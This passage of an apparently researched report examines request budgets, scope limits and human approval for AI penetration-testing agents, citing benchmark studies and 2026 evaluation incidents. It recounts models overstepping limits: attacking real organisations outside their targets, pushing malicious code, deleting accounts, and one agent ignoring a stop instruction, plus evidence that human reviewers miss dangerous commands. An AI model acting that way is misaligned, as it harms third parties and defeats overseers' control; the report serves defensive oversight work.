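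Each agent made two attempts at every task, one with only the running application and one with its source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. Six agents, each with a different model, made 1,584 attempts and succeeded in 231 of them, or 14.6%. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts. The spending cap ended only eight of the 1,353 failed attempts.

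The researchers then raised the caps to 60 minutes and $50 for ten vulnerabilities that all six agents had missed. They also added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 attempts, eight succeeded, 131 failed, and the model providers' safeguards blocked 21, including all 20 with GPT-6 Astra. Seven of the ten vulnerabilities remained unsolved.

Five of the eight successes came within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so only three of the 139 attempts that ran succeeded by using the extra budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not in the first round, had four of the eight successes, Opus 4.8 had three, and GPT-5.4 had one. Even if all four of Sol's successes were among the five quick ones, the fifth must have come from a model that had failed the same task before and succeeded on another try within the original limits.

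Three in 139 is probably a low estimate of what more time can achieve, because nobody had solved any of the ten tasks before. In the first round, 525 of the failed attempts targeted vulnerabilities that another attempt had found. Those attempts may have come closer to succeeding, but the experiment did not give them more time.

The extra budget also let some agents continue with unproductive searches. One attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 on theories about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, none of which led to the vulnerability. Another took 238 turns and tried 10,000 possible ID numbers before time ran out, without reporting anything. It cost $13.18, under the $50 cap, but at one request per number, that search alone would have required ten times a budget of 1,000 requests.

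These results provide little evidence of what the newest models could do with budgets many times larger, because GPT-6 Astra never got past its provider's safeguards and no attempt could spend more than $50. Even a $50 cap is expensive to apply widely. Across all 1,584 attempts, it would allow up to $79,200 in charges, compared with $7,920 under the original caps.

### Turn and request caps in *VAST*

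More turns made a clearer difference in one of the experiments in *VAST*. Three models made 126 runs against six practice systems, with up to 40 turns per run, and 88 runs succeeded. *VAST* also scored the same runs as if they had ended at turn 22, when 78 had succeeded. Ten of the 48 runs still unsolved at that point succeeded in the next 18 turns, or ten of 30 if we leave out one system that no run solved. Each model gained two to four successful runs.

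This gain is much larger than the one Yang and colleagues found, although the budget less than doubled. The choice of tasks probably explains the difference. *VAST*'s runs covered the whole set, including systems that agents usually solved, while Yang and colleagues extended only attempts at tasks that no agent had solved. Extra budget probably helps most with tasks of medium difficulty, because agents solve easy ones quickly and may lack the right idea for the hardest ones.

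A second experiment in the paper capped total requests. It used nine vulnerabilities, each in a plain version and in a version that the agent could reach only through a multi-step workflow, such as creating records and finalising a draft. With 40 turns and 120 requests per run, a DeepSeek model solved seven of the nine plain versions and none of the multi-step versions. The paper does not report how many of these 18 runs ended because the requests ran out.

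Two other models, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3, then tried the nine longer versions with 500 turns and no request limit. Each solved one, Grok in 138 turns and 257 requests and GLM in 153 turns and 167 requests, so the earlier caps would have stopped both. But the models changed along with the caps, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

In all 16 failed runs, the model stopped on its own before reaching 500 turns, after an average of 360 requests by *VAST*'s count. One run ended after only 15 requests when the model refused to continue on safety grounds. Raising the turn limit further would therefore not have changed the results of this experiment, although restarting the failed runs might have.

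### Budget or better information

Information about the target made a larger difference than budget in both studies. *VAST* compared three prompts over 270 runs on ten vulnerabilities, each in three versions with increasingly strict workflows. It tested every prompt with the same three models, a limit of 40 turns and no limit on requests.

| Prompt | Solved | Average requests | Runs that the turn limit ended |
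|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 12 of 90 | 56 | 64 |
| General hint about what to read | 14 of 90 | 44 | 62 |
| Full guide to the workflow | 76 of 90 | 23 | 6 |

The guide raised the number of solved runs sixfold and more than halved the requests. With the guide, the average run took 17 turns. Without it (top row), the 40-turn limit ended 64 of the 90 runs, which on its own might suggest that the limit was too low.

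The system that no run had solved is an even clearer case, because solving it required the name of an internal component that the system did not list. Over 18 runs, the agents guessed 67 different names, all of them wrong. When the researchers added the installed components to a directory that the agents could read, all 18 new runs succeeded, averaging six requests each.

Yang and colleagues found smaller effects in the same direction. Access to source code raised the success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%. On a sample of 20 vulnerabilities, restoring the software's names and versions raised the rate from 21.3% to 40.8%. Part of the second gain came from models recalling what they knew about well-known products, so a firm that wrote its own invoice site is unlikely to get the same gain by giving the agent the site's name.

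An owner considering a larger budget could therefore first give the agent documentation, source code or a description of the workflow, which may also reduce traffic. The gain would probably be smaller than in *VAST*, because the guide in that paper described the workflow almost step by step, and few owners have documentation that fits an agent's task so closely.

### Why failed runs are long

The best-known cut-off comes from an older experiment. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) ran MAPTA, an agent based on GPT-5, on 104 practice challenges. It solved 80 of them, with model charges totaling $21.38. Newer models may well do better, but the paper is still useful because it records the resources each run used.

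Solved challenges had a median cost of about 7 cents and a median time of 96 seconds, compared with 36 cents and 509 seconds for unsolved ones. Runs with more tool calls were less likely to succeed (correlation −0.66), as were runs with higher cost (−0.61), more tokens (−0.59) and longer times (−0.56).

David and Gervais suggest using these patterns to stop runs early, at about 40 tool calls, 30 cents or 300 seconds. The 40-call limit comes from the successful runs, 95% of which took no more than about that many calls. They did not compare it with other cut-offs, so it has not been shown to be the best one.

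By the same definition, about four of the 80 successes took more than 40 calls. Only 24 runs failed, so at most 28 runs passed 40 calls, and at least one in seven of those succeeded. Stopping them all at 40 calls would have saved less than the whole bill of $21.38, or under $5.35 for each lost success. That limit would be a poor choice for an owner who values a finding at $200, unless the extra calls put a heavy load on the site.

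The correlation between long runs and failure can't justify a cut-off, because failed runs would be long even if extra steps improved an agent's chances of success. David and Gervais themselves think the correlation probably reflects the difficulty of the challenges. A hard challenge takes more steps and is more likely to end in failure, so long runs and failures occur together without one causing the other.

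Failed runs also last longer for a simpler reason, which is that a run ends when the agent succeeds but otherwise continues until the agent gives up or reaches a limit. Suppose every challenge is equally hard, each tool call has a 2% chance of success, and the limit is 100 calls. About 87% of runs succeed, after an average of 35 calls, while every failed run takes 100. The failed runs are nearly three times as long, yet the 90th call is as likely to succeed as the first. Stopping at 40 calls would reduce the success rate from 87% to 55%.

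Results under one limit can also hide the benefit of a higher one. For example, an agent might face 80 easy tasks that take ten calls each and 20 hard ones that take 60. With a limit of 50 calls per task, it would solve every easy task by the tenth call and none of the hard ones. A limit of 60 would let it solve them all, but an operator who saw only the first results might conclude that calls beyond the tenth are wasted.

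The relationship can reverse. David and Gervais also tested ten open-source applications with a fuller version of their agent, which had access to the source code. These tests continued after the agent found a first weakness. The six tests that found something averaged $4.84, and the four that found nothing averaged $1.94. David and Gervais write that some of the most expensive tests found nothing, but in their table none of those four cost more than $2.11. A promising lead gives an agent more to investigate, so high spending in an open-ended test may be a sign of progress.

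The stopping rule for a request budget depends on a different figure, the chance of success among runs that have reached a given point without succeeding. The ten out of 48 in *VAST* and the one in seven from MAPTA are rough estimates of this chance, though both cover all the remaining turns or calls rather than just the next one. An operator can calculate the same figure from past runs if the log includes failures and records when each success occurred.

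### Dividing one budget among several machines

When an agent tests a whole network, spending more on one machine leaves less for the others. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) studied this from an attacker's point of view in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*. Honeypots are decoy systems that defenders set up to attract and observe intruders. The laboratory network had eight honeypots and twelve genuine machines with deliberate vulnerabilities. The budget was the cost of running the language model, including the calls needed to choose a tool and read its output.

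The policy does not give each machine a fixed share. It first rejects machines that look too much like decoys, then ranks the rest by a score and sends the agent to the highest. The score is:

b · V − (1 − b) · P − μ · s

Here b is a rating from 0 to 1 of how genuine the machine looks, V is the severity of its known vulnerability on the same scale, and P is the penalty for entering a decoy, which the paper sets at 0.438. s is the budget already used on the machine, and μ, which starts at 10, determines how heavily that use counts.

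Suppose two machines have these ratings, and costs are in dollars:

| Machine | b | V | Score at the start | Score after 3 cents on machine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.586 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.342 | 0.342 |

The agent begins with machine 1, which has a less severe vulnerability but looks more genuine. If it hasn't succeeded after spending three cents, it moves to machine 2. After gaining access to a machine, the agent checks again whether it is a decoy and leaves if it probably is.

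The policy also adjusts μ to keep spending on schedule. When a round costs more than planned, it raises μ, and the agent abandons expensive machines sooner. The plan allows more spending in the early rounds. If the operator expects a $10 budget to last between 10 and 20 rounds, the plan allows about 59 cents a round for the first ten rounds, then gradually less, down to about 30 cents in the twentieth.

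Xie and colleagues conclude that agents with this policy could allocate their budget effectively in the test network. Part of that success may come from the network's design, because the genuine machines could send data to the researchers' collection server but the decoys could not, and the second check used this difference. An agent using this check might mistake a genuine server behind a strict firewall for a decoy and stop testing it. Also, 12 of the 20 machines were genuine, so an agent that picked one at random would have chosen a genuine machine 60% of the time.

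Lowering a machine's score because an agent has already spent money on it is only a shortcut. Past spending is some evidence of difficulty, since a machine that has resisted many attempts is probably harder than it looked. But the score would fall just as much if the agent had spent the money completing four of the five steps it needed. An operator who uses such a rule could let the agent finish a sequence of steps if it is still making progress.

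### An experiment that isolates the budget

To find out what a larger budget achieves, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same tasks with randomly assigned caps.

1. **Choose the tasks first.** The researchers select them before anyone knows which ones the agent can solve, so that the set isn't limited to tasks that have already defeated it.
2. **Assign the caps.** Each attempt gets a limit of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 requests by chance. The model, prompt, tools and time limit stay the same.
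3. **Repeat each task.** Several attempts under every cap help to separate the effect of the budget from luck.
4. **Keep every attempt.** The results include failures and blocked attempts, along with the number of requests sent before each success.
5. **Compare within tasks.** The researchers calculate how much the success rate on each task changes with the cap, and then average the changes.

Every cap would then have the same share of hard tasks, so those tasks could not make long runs look useless. The comparison would also show whether the extra requests found weaknesses or only added traffic.

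A method that needs fewer runs is to give every run the highest cap and count how many had succeeded by each lower one, as *VAST* did at turn 22. This works if the agent has no information about its limit. But an agent that is told how many requests remain can plan around that number, and might skip a long search if it had only 500. For such agents, only separate runs under each cap reliably measure success at that cap.

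The experiment should also compare one long run with several short ones. Two runs of 1,000 requests can send the site as much traffic as one run of 2,000, but the second short run starts without the mistaken assumptions of the first. The quick successes in the extended test by Yang and colleagues suggest that a fresh start sometimes helps. The researchers also repeated 20 attempts under unchanged conditions. Five of the ten earlier successes failed, and all ten earlier failures failed again. The researchers deliberately included the five reversals in this sample, so it shows that results can change between attempts but not how often.

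Cost is one obstacle to such a study. Researchers would need about 900 independent attempts under each of two caps to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 15% to 20%. At up to $50 per attempt, the attempts under the larger cap alone could cost $45,000. Testing both caps on the same tasks should reduce the number of attempts needed, especially if some tasks are much harder than others.

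## Harm that a request limit does not prevent

A higher request limit gives an agent more chances to find a weakness, but also to do damage. A limit works well against damage that builds up over thousands of requests, but some damage takes only one request, which even a very low limit allows.

### Volume harm and single-request harm

Suppose an agent with a limit of 1,000 requests tests the live invoice site instead of the copy. The site locks an account after five failed logins, and its administrators can press a button to export the customer list or email every customer.

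| Harm | Requests needed | Most that 1,000 requests could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading the server | Thousands in a short time | Little, if a rate limit also applies |
| Locking customers out | 5 per customer | 200 locked accounts |
| Deleting invoices one by one | 1 per invoice | 1,000 deleted invoices |
| Exporting the customer list | 1 | The whole list |
| Emailing every customer | 1 | 1,000 emails to each customer |

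Cutting the budget to 100 would reduce the locked accounts to 20 and the deleted invoices to 100. It would not protect the customer list, because the first export exposes everyone on it.

### The chance of one harmful request

If each request has the same small probability p of causing serious harm, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful request among N is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

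With p at 1 in 10,000, different budgets carry these risks:

| Requests | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |

An owner who accepted a 0.1% risk could allow only ten requests, too few for a useful test. Making each request safer works much better than lowering the limit. If p fell to 1 in a million, 1,000 requests would carry the same 0.1% risk.

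The risks are rarely equal, however. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 requests only read pages and are harmless, while the other ten change data and each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm. The average risk per request is still 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is about 9.6%. If the agent makes those ten changes early, a budget of 100 requests leaves the total risk at about 9.6%. Blocking the ten changes would remove that risk and still leave 990 requests for testing.

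The risks of individual requests are also not independent, because an agent that mistakes a stranger's server for its target may send that server many harmful requests. The harm then falls in fewer runs, but each of those runs is worse.

A budget also does not reduce the worst outcome. In the earlier cost calculation, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $30,000 fault added $0.30 per request. A 1 in 10 million chance of a $3 million loss adds the same amount, so the formula gives the same budget for both. A small firm could pay for the first accident but might not survive the second. For losses of that size, the owner has to make the harmful action impossible or limit what it can damage.

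### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Several incidents in 2026 show what agents can do outside their intended targets. They happened while AI developers and evaluators were measuring models' capabilities, usually with some safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a commercial testing agent would cause harm. The judgements below about what a request budget would have changed are inferences.

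The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

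Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If the 19 actions had been spread at random over all 122 runs, they would have occurred in about 18 runs on average, rather than ten. AISI traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

A tight request limit might have cut that activity short, but submitting the malicious code could take only one request. The project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, rejected the code. AISI's staff also ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert. People therefore changed the outcome, although AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

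A scope check would have had to permit downloads but refuse submissions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. If the list of permitted sites had included GitHub, which hosts many public software projects, a check on the destination alone would also have let the agent submit code there.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub that later agents found and used, so even separate runs were not fully independent. Limits set for each agent offer less protection when many agents work together. *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (AFP, 2026) described the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With nearly 700 agents, a limit of 1,000 requests per agent would still have allowed about 700,000 requests in total.

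### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's machine. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had supplied the test environment.

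In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and published timelines that number each model's actions. An action is closer to a tool call than to a request, but the timelines show when the trouble began.

| Model | Turned towards real systems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Committed to its plan at action 67 | Its harmful upload ran on 15 systems, and it entered a security company's database |
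| Internal research model | Scanned neighbouring systems from action 740 | It entered other organisations' systems, then stopped after identifying a real company at action 1,238 |
| Opus 4.7 | Found a real company at action 1,816 | It downloaded every user's email address and deleted a user account |

A cap of 700 actions would have ended the research model's run and the Opus 4.7 run before either model attacked another organisation, because both models had first worked at length on their intended targets. This supports using budgets, but the same cap might not have stopped Mythos 5 in time, and it would also end legitimate tests that need more steps.

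Opus 4.7 deleted the account within 97 actions of finding the real company, so a new limit of 100 actions starting at that point would not have prevented the deletion. Deleting the account and downloading users' chat histories together took only two actions. By the model's own count, the service had 433 users.

A request limit also doesn't control how often other people's machines act on what an agent sends. In the Mythos 5 case, the upload was online for about an hour, and 15 systems fetched and ran it. A counter on the agent's traffic would have missed those downloads because the systems made them themselves.

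The research model scanned about 9,000 targets. If each target took one request, a limit of 1,000 requests would have stopped the scan after about a ninth of them, but the model might already have reached a vulnerable system by then.

In the January incident, a token budget stopped the run, but only after the harm had occurred. An early version of Opus 4.6 had gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

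Both that incident and the research model's began when the intended target became unreachable. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to its target. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. A health check that ended the run when the target became unreachable would probably have prevented both incidents, whatever the budget.

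A working stop command might have helped too. Anthropic reran the research model from the moment its target disappeared, with instructions that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model ended the task within four turns in every rerun. When Anthropic reran it without such a command, from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

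Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A scope check on every destination would probably have prevented them too. A person watching the logs during the runs, which took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, might also have noticed the real targets. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything.

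### The Meta and Google cases

Meta's Muse Spark model entered another company's systems during a test that Irregular had also misconfigured. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) relays a report that the model changed the company's internal system. Irregular called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. If so, isolation or a scope check would probably have prevented this incident too. It is unclear whether a request limit would have helped, because no count of the model's requests is available.

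Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test run by Irregular. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). A scope rule that identified the target only by name could have approved the wrong company. The rule has to list exact addresses, and someone has to confirm who owns them.

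Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that, according to Google's head of security engineering, the model stopped in all three cases. It had already gained access by then. Irregular said it notified the relevant developers in late July, roughly two months after the Google incident. A person reviewing the logs in May could have raised the alarm much sooner, but only a check before access would have kept the model out.

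These cases also show that the parties to a test need to agree in writing on internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. An unnamed source told Sabin that developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

### How far clearer instructions help

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run to test how much clearer instructions would have helped. With the original text, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. A warning on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

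That is a large effect for one note, and operators have good reason to include one. But Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Edits that made its environment look more real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Newer models still take harmful actions in simulations, so an operator can't assume that the next model will need fewer external limits. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The rates on real systems may differ.

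AISI has since changed its test environment. It promised in its *Incident Report* to add finer network controls, monitoring during each run, and limits set in advance on what an agent could do if it went beyond its task. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

### Limits on what a request can reach or change

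An operator can reduce single-request harm by controlling where requests go, which accounts they use, what they can change and whose data they can touch. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* recommends a similar approach, with internet, email and file-transfer access restricted by default and only the permissions that the task requires. Each limit has gaps of its own:

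| Limit | Harm it reduces | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist | Access to strangers' systems | Damage to an approved system |
| Test accounts | Lockouts and changes to customers' accounts | A weakness may expose other customers |
| Read-only access | Deleted or altered data | Exposure of personal data |
| Copy with invented data | Loss or exposure of real data | The copy may still reach real services |

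A network allowlist for the invoice site might permit connections only to the test copy. If the agent needs extra tools, the operator can download them beforehand, which avoids the difficulty with GitHub in AISI's test. Before the run, the operator should also try to reach an outside address from the testing machine and confirm that it fails. In Irregular's tests, this check could have revealed the open connection before any model used it.

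Test accounts keep ordinary mistakes from affecting customers. If the agent tries too many passwords for test customer B, it locks only a test account. But the agent is also looking for weaknesses that let one customer reach another's data. On a live site, an agent that has opened B's invoice, number 1042, might try 1043 and expose a real customer's data. The mediator can prevent this by allowing access to only the two test invoices, which are enough to prove the weakness.

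Read-only access works best when the database itself rejects changes. A rule in the mediator that blocks certain kinds of web request is weaker, because some badly designed sites delete a record when a visitor opens a link. Read-only access prevents legitimate checks, such as whether customer A can delete customer B's invoice. The agent can run those checks on a copy of the system, where the owner can restore any deleted record.

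A copy of the site protects personal data only if the data in it is invented. If the owner copies the real customer database, the agent can expose the same names and addresses as on the live site. Unless the owner disconnects the copy from real services, it might also email customers or charge their cards. A copy can also differ from the live site, for example by lacking an old password that still works there. To find such differences, the owner can follow the main test with a short one on the live site, using test accounts and read-only access.

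## Human decisions while the test is running

An operator restricts the agent's access before the test starts, but the agent may find a way in that nobody knew about. Someone has to decide during the run whether the agent may use it. A review of the final report would come too late, because an adaptive agent builds its next steps on what it has already found.

A false finding wastes requests. If 30% of promising leads are false and the agent typically spends 150 requests following one up, checking each lead as it appears would save an average of 45 requests per lead. A true finding can cause a more serious problem, since it may open access that the owner did not foresee when setting the scope. But many findings can wait until after the run for a person to confirm them. For example, if the invoice site never logs out idle customers, that gives the agent no new access.

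### A password in a settings file

Suppose the agent has used 412 of its 1,000 requests on the test copy of the invoice site when it finds an old settings file containing the username "reports" and a password. The model proposes using them to log in to the site's administration page.

The file alone doesn't show whether or where the password works. The password might be a placeholder that never worked, and the agent could waste requests trying it in one place after another. It might work only on the test copy, which holds invented data. Or the firm may have copied the file from its live site, where the same password opens every real customer's invoices.

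The review of 111 studies that Markovic describes recommends keeping a record before an agent tries any credential it has found. The record covers where the credential came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on, when it expires and which method of checking it the owner has authorised. OWASP's standard includes "Credential and Secret Lifecycle Governance" from Tier 2. The person deciding about this login also needs to know its likely effect and how many requests remain:

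| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Old settings file on the test copy, request 412 |
| Owner | Unknown; the username suggests a reporting service |
| Permitted target | Test copy only |
| Proposed action | One login to the test copy's administration page |
| Likely effect | May open an administrator's account; five failed attempts would lock it |
| Expiry | Unknown |
| Requests left | 588, including 50 reserved for cleanup |

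The mediator should fill in the origin, target and number of requests left from its own log, because the model may have recorded the password under the wrong machine. It can hide the password, which the reviewer does not need to see.

1. **Hold.** The mediator blocks every login with the found password. The agent continues with file uploads in the meantime.
2. **Ask the owner.** The operator telephones the firm, whose administrator finds that the password works on both the test copy and the live site.
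3. **Approve narrowly.** The operator allows one login to the test copy within the next 15 minutes, to view one page and change nothing.
4. **Enforce the approval.** The mediator permits that login and refuses the same password anywhere else. If the agent proposes a different target, the operator has to decide again.
5. **Check the effect.** The administrator looks in the site's own records to see whether the login succeeded. The review warns against letting one model both carry out an action and judge its success.

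The telephone call has already confirmed the most serious part of the finding, that a readable file contained a working password, without any request to the live site. The firm can change the password that day instead of waiting for the report.

If the operator refuses the login, it must be clear what the refusal covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI assistants. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent forbidden to use the password on the administration page might try it on the database next.

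### Four approval designs

An operator can ask for decisions at different points in a test, and the timing determines whether anyone sees the password before the agent uses it.

| Design | When a person decides | What happens to the found password |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | Before each command runs | The login waits, as one of perhaps 200 requests for approval |
| By impact | Before actions that could do more than a set amount of harm | The login waits if the rules cover newly found passwords |
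| Phase changes or budget instalments | Before the next stage or the next 300 requests | The agent may use it before the next checkpoint |
| Monitoring with a stop button | When the person notices a problem | The login has probably happened before anyone reacts |

OWASP's *Implementation Guide* describes approval levels based on impact for requirement APTS-SC-006, which is mandatory from Tier 2. Low-impact actions run automatically, medium-impact actions need standard approval, and high-impact actions need approval from someone with more authority. Critical actions need a senior person's approval and live confirmation from the operator. The guide also advises basing these levels on cumulative impact instead of judging each action alone. For example, if a site locks accounts after five failed logins, each attempt looks minor, but the fifth locks a customer out.

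Checkpoints between phases work well for decisions about direction, such as whether to use the next 300 requests on file uploads or password resets. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. But a checkpoint limits only how far the agent can go before the next decision, so the actions in between need other controls.

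A stop button works best against harm that builds up over time. At ten requests a second, an agent sends 50 more requests in the five seconds a person might take to notice a problem and press the button. The button must also cut off the agent's tools directly, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. APTS requires "Real-Time Monitoring and Intervention Capability" and an "Immediate Kill Switch with State Dump" at Tier 1.

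APTS combines several of these designs. APTS-HO-001 requires advance approval at the two lower autonomy levels, which OWASP calls Assisted and Supervised. APTS-HO-010 requires "Mandatory Human Decision Points Before Irreversible Actions", and its title contains no exception for more autonomous products. APTS-HO-011 requires a framework for escalating unexpected findings, which would suit the password case well. All three requirements are in Tier 1.

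### Command approval in AutoPentest

*AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) describes an early testing agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. By default, the program showed the user each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and waited for a yes or no. If the user declined, the agent received a generic message saying so.

In experiments on three practice machines in June 2024, the reviewer mainly checked that each command targeted the right machine and would not cause a denial of service. The reviewer very rarely refused a command, and Henke suggests that this may point to a way to remove command approval in future. The paper proposes safeguards such as filtering commands by address. This division of work is sensible because a mediator can compare addresses and cap request rates more consistently than a person can.

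Rare refusals are weak evidence that approval is unnecessary, though. A reviewer might refuse few commands because little is wrong with them, or because the reviewer has stopped reading them. AutoPentest's human review also covered only shell commands, while its agents could run Python scripts and control a browser. A script could therefore have sent 1,000 requests without approval.

Approval also did not prevent waste. One of the ten runs cost $41.10, or 43% of the total model charges, mainly because an agent kept repeating commands after failing at its task. Henke refused commands only on safety grounds, to avoid steering the agent towards the known solution. An operator in a real test has no such reason to hold back, but may not notice that a command is the tenth attempt at the same thing when reviewing commands one at a time. Showing the number of similar attempts beside each request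 would make the repetition obvious.

### The cost of 200 approvals

If a test that was meant to run by itself needs 200 approvals and each takes two minutes, a person spends 6 hours and 40 minutes on them, which is most of a working day.

The delay can be much longer than the work. If the person is busy elsewhere and takes ten minutes on average to respond, and the agent waits each time, the 200 approvals add more than 33 hours to the test. Login sessions may expire during the waits, and the agent then has to send extra requests to log in again.

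People can spend less time on approvals by deciding faster or by switching the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had advance approval for everything, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts did not give users enough information to decide.

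### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe.

A better test is to plant a bad request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

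Anthropic published these figures to support its automatic alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in an artificial environment instead of on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. A security tester with a client's system at stake might do much better. But many commands in a legitimate security test look dangerous, so a harmful one would stand out less.

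Participants in Yan's experiment were more cautious but still approved many actions they should have rejected. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved those seven 40% of the time and spent less than eight seconds per action on average.

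Survey evidence suggests that general carefulness does not stop people from approving agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from 67% among the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they do not show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. But they give operators little reason to expect a security background alone to keep a reviewer attentive.

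An operator can measure how reliably a reviewer enforces the scope by planting harmless fake requests among the real ones, as the vendor did. If the reviewer approves 12 of 20 fake requests aimed at a server outside the scope, the operator should not rely on that reviewer to enforce it.

### Fewer decisions with better information

The fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason to ask less often. Suppose impact rules let 185 of the 200 commands run automatically and send 15 to a person. If the person spends six minutes on each decision, three times as long as before, the 15 take an hour and a half, less than a quarter of the previous total. AWS likewise warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping. APTS recommends, but does not require, "Alert Fatigue Mitigation and Smart Aggregation" from Tier 2.

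But reducing the number of prompts is not enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time.

A third group in that experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Still, an operator who already knows that an action is unacceptable should prohibit it in advance instead of deciding when asked. One such rule for the invoice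 site is "never use a found password on the live site".

The request also has to show what would happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving a short command to run a script authorises all the code in that script. An operator learns almost nothing from "run check.py", but can judge the effect of "send 250 read-only requests to the test copy", and the mediator can enforce it. Wu and colleagues found some support for showing concrete information. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review, though this may reflect the kind of people who inspect changes rather than the inspection itself.

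Fewer approvals also mean that most actions run without a person reviewing them first. Anthropic's automatic check missed 11% of the planted commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Actions that run automatically therefore need hard limits on which systems they can reach and what they can change, so that an action that should have needed approval does little damage if it runs without it.

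### Who decides when to ask

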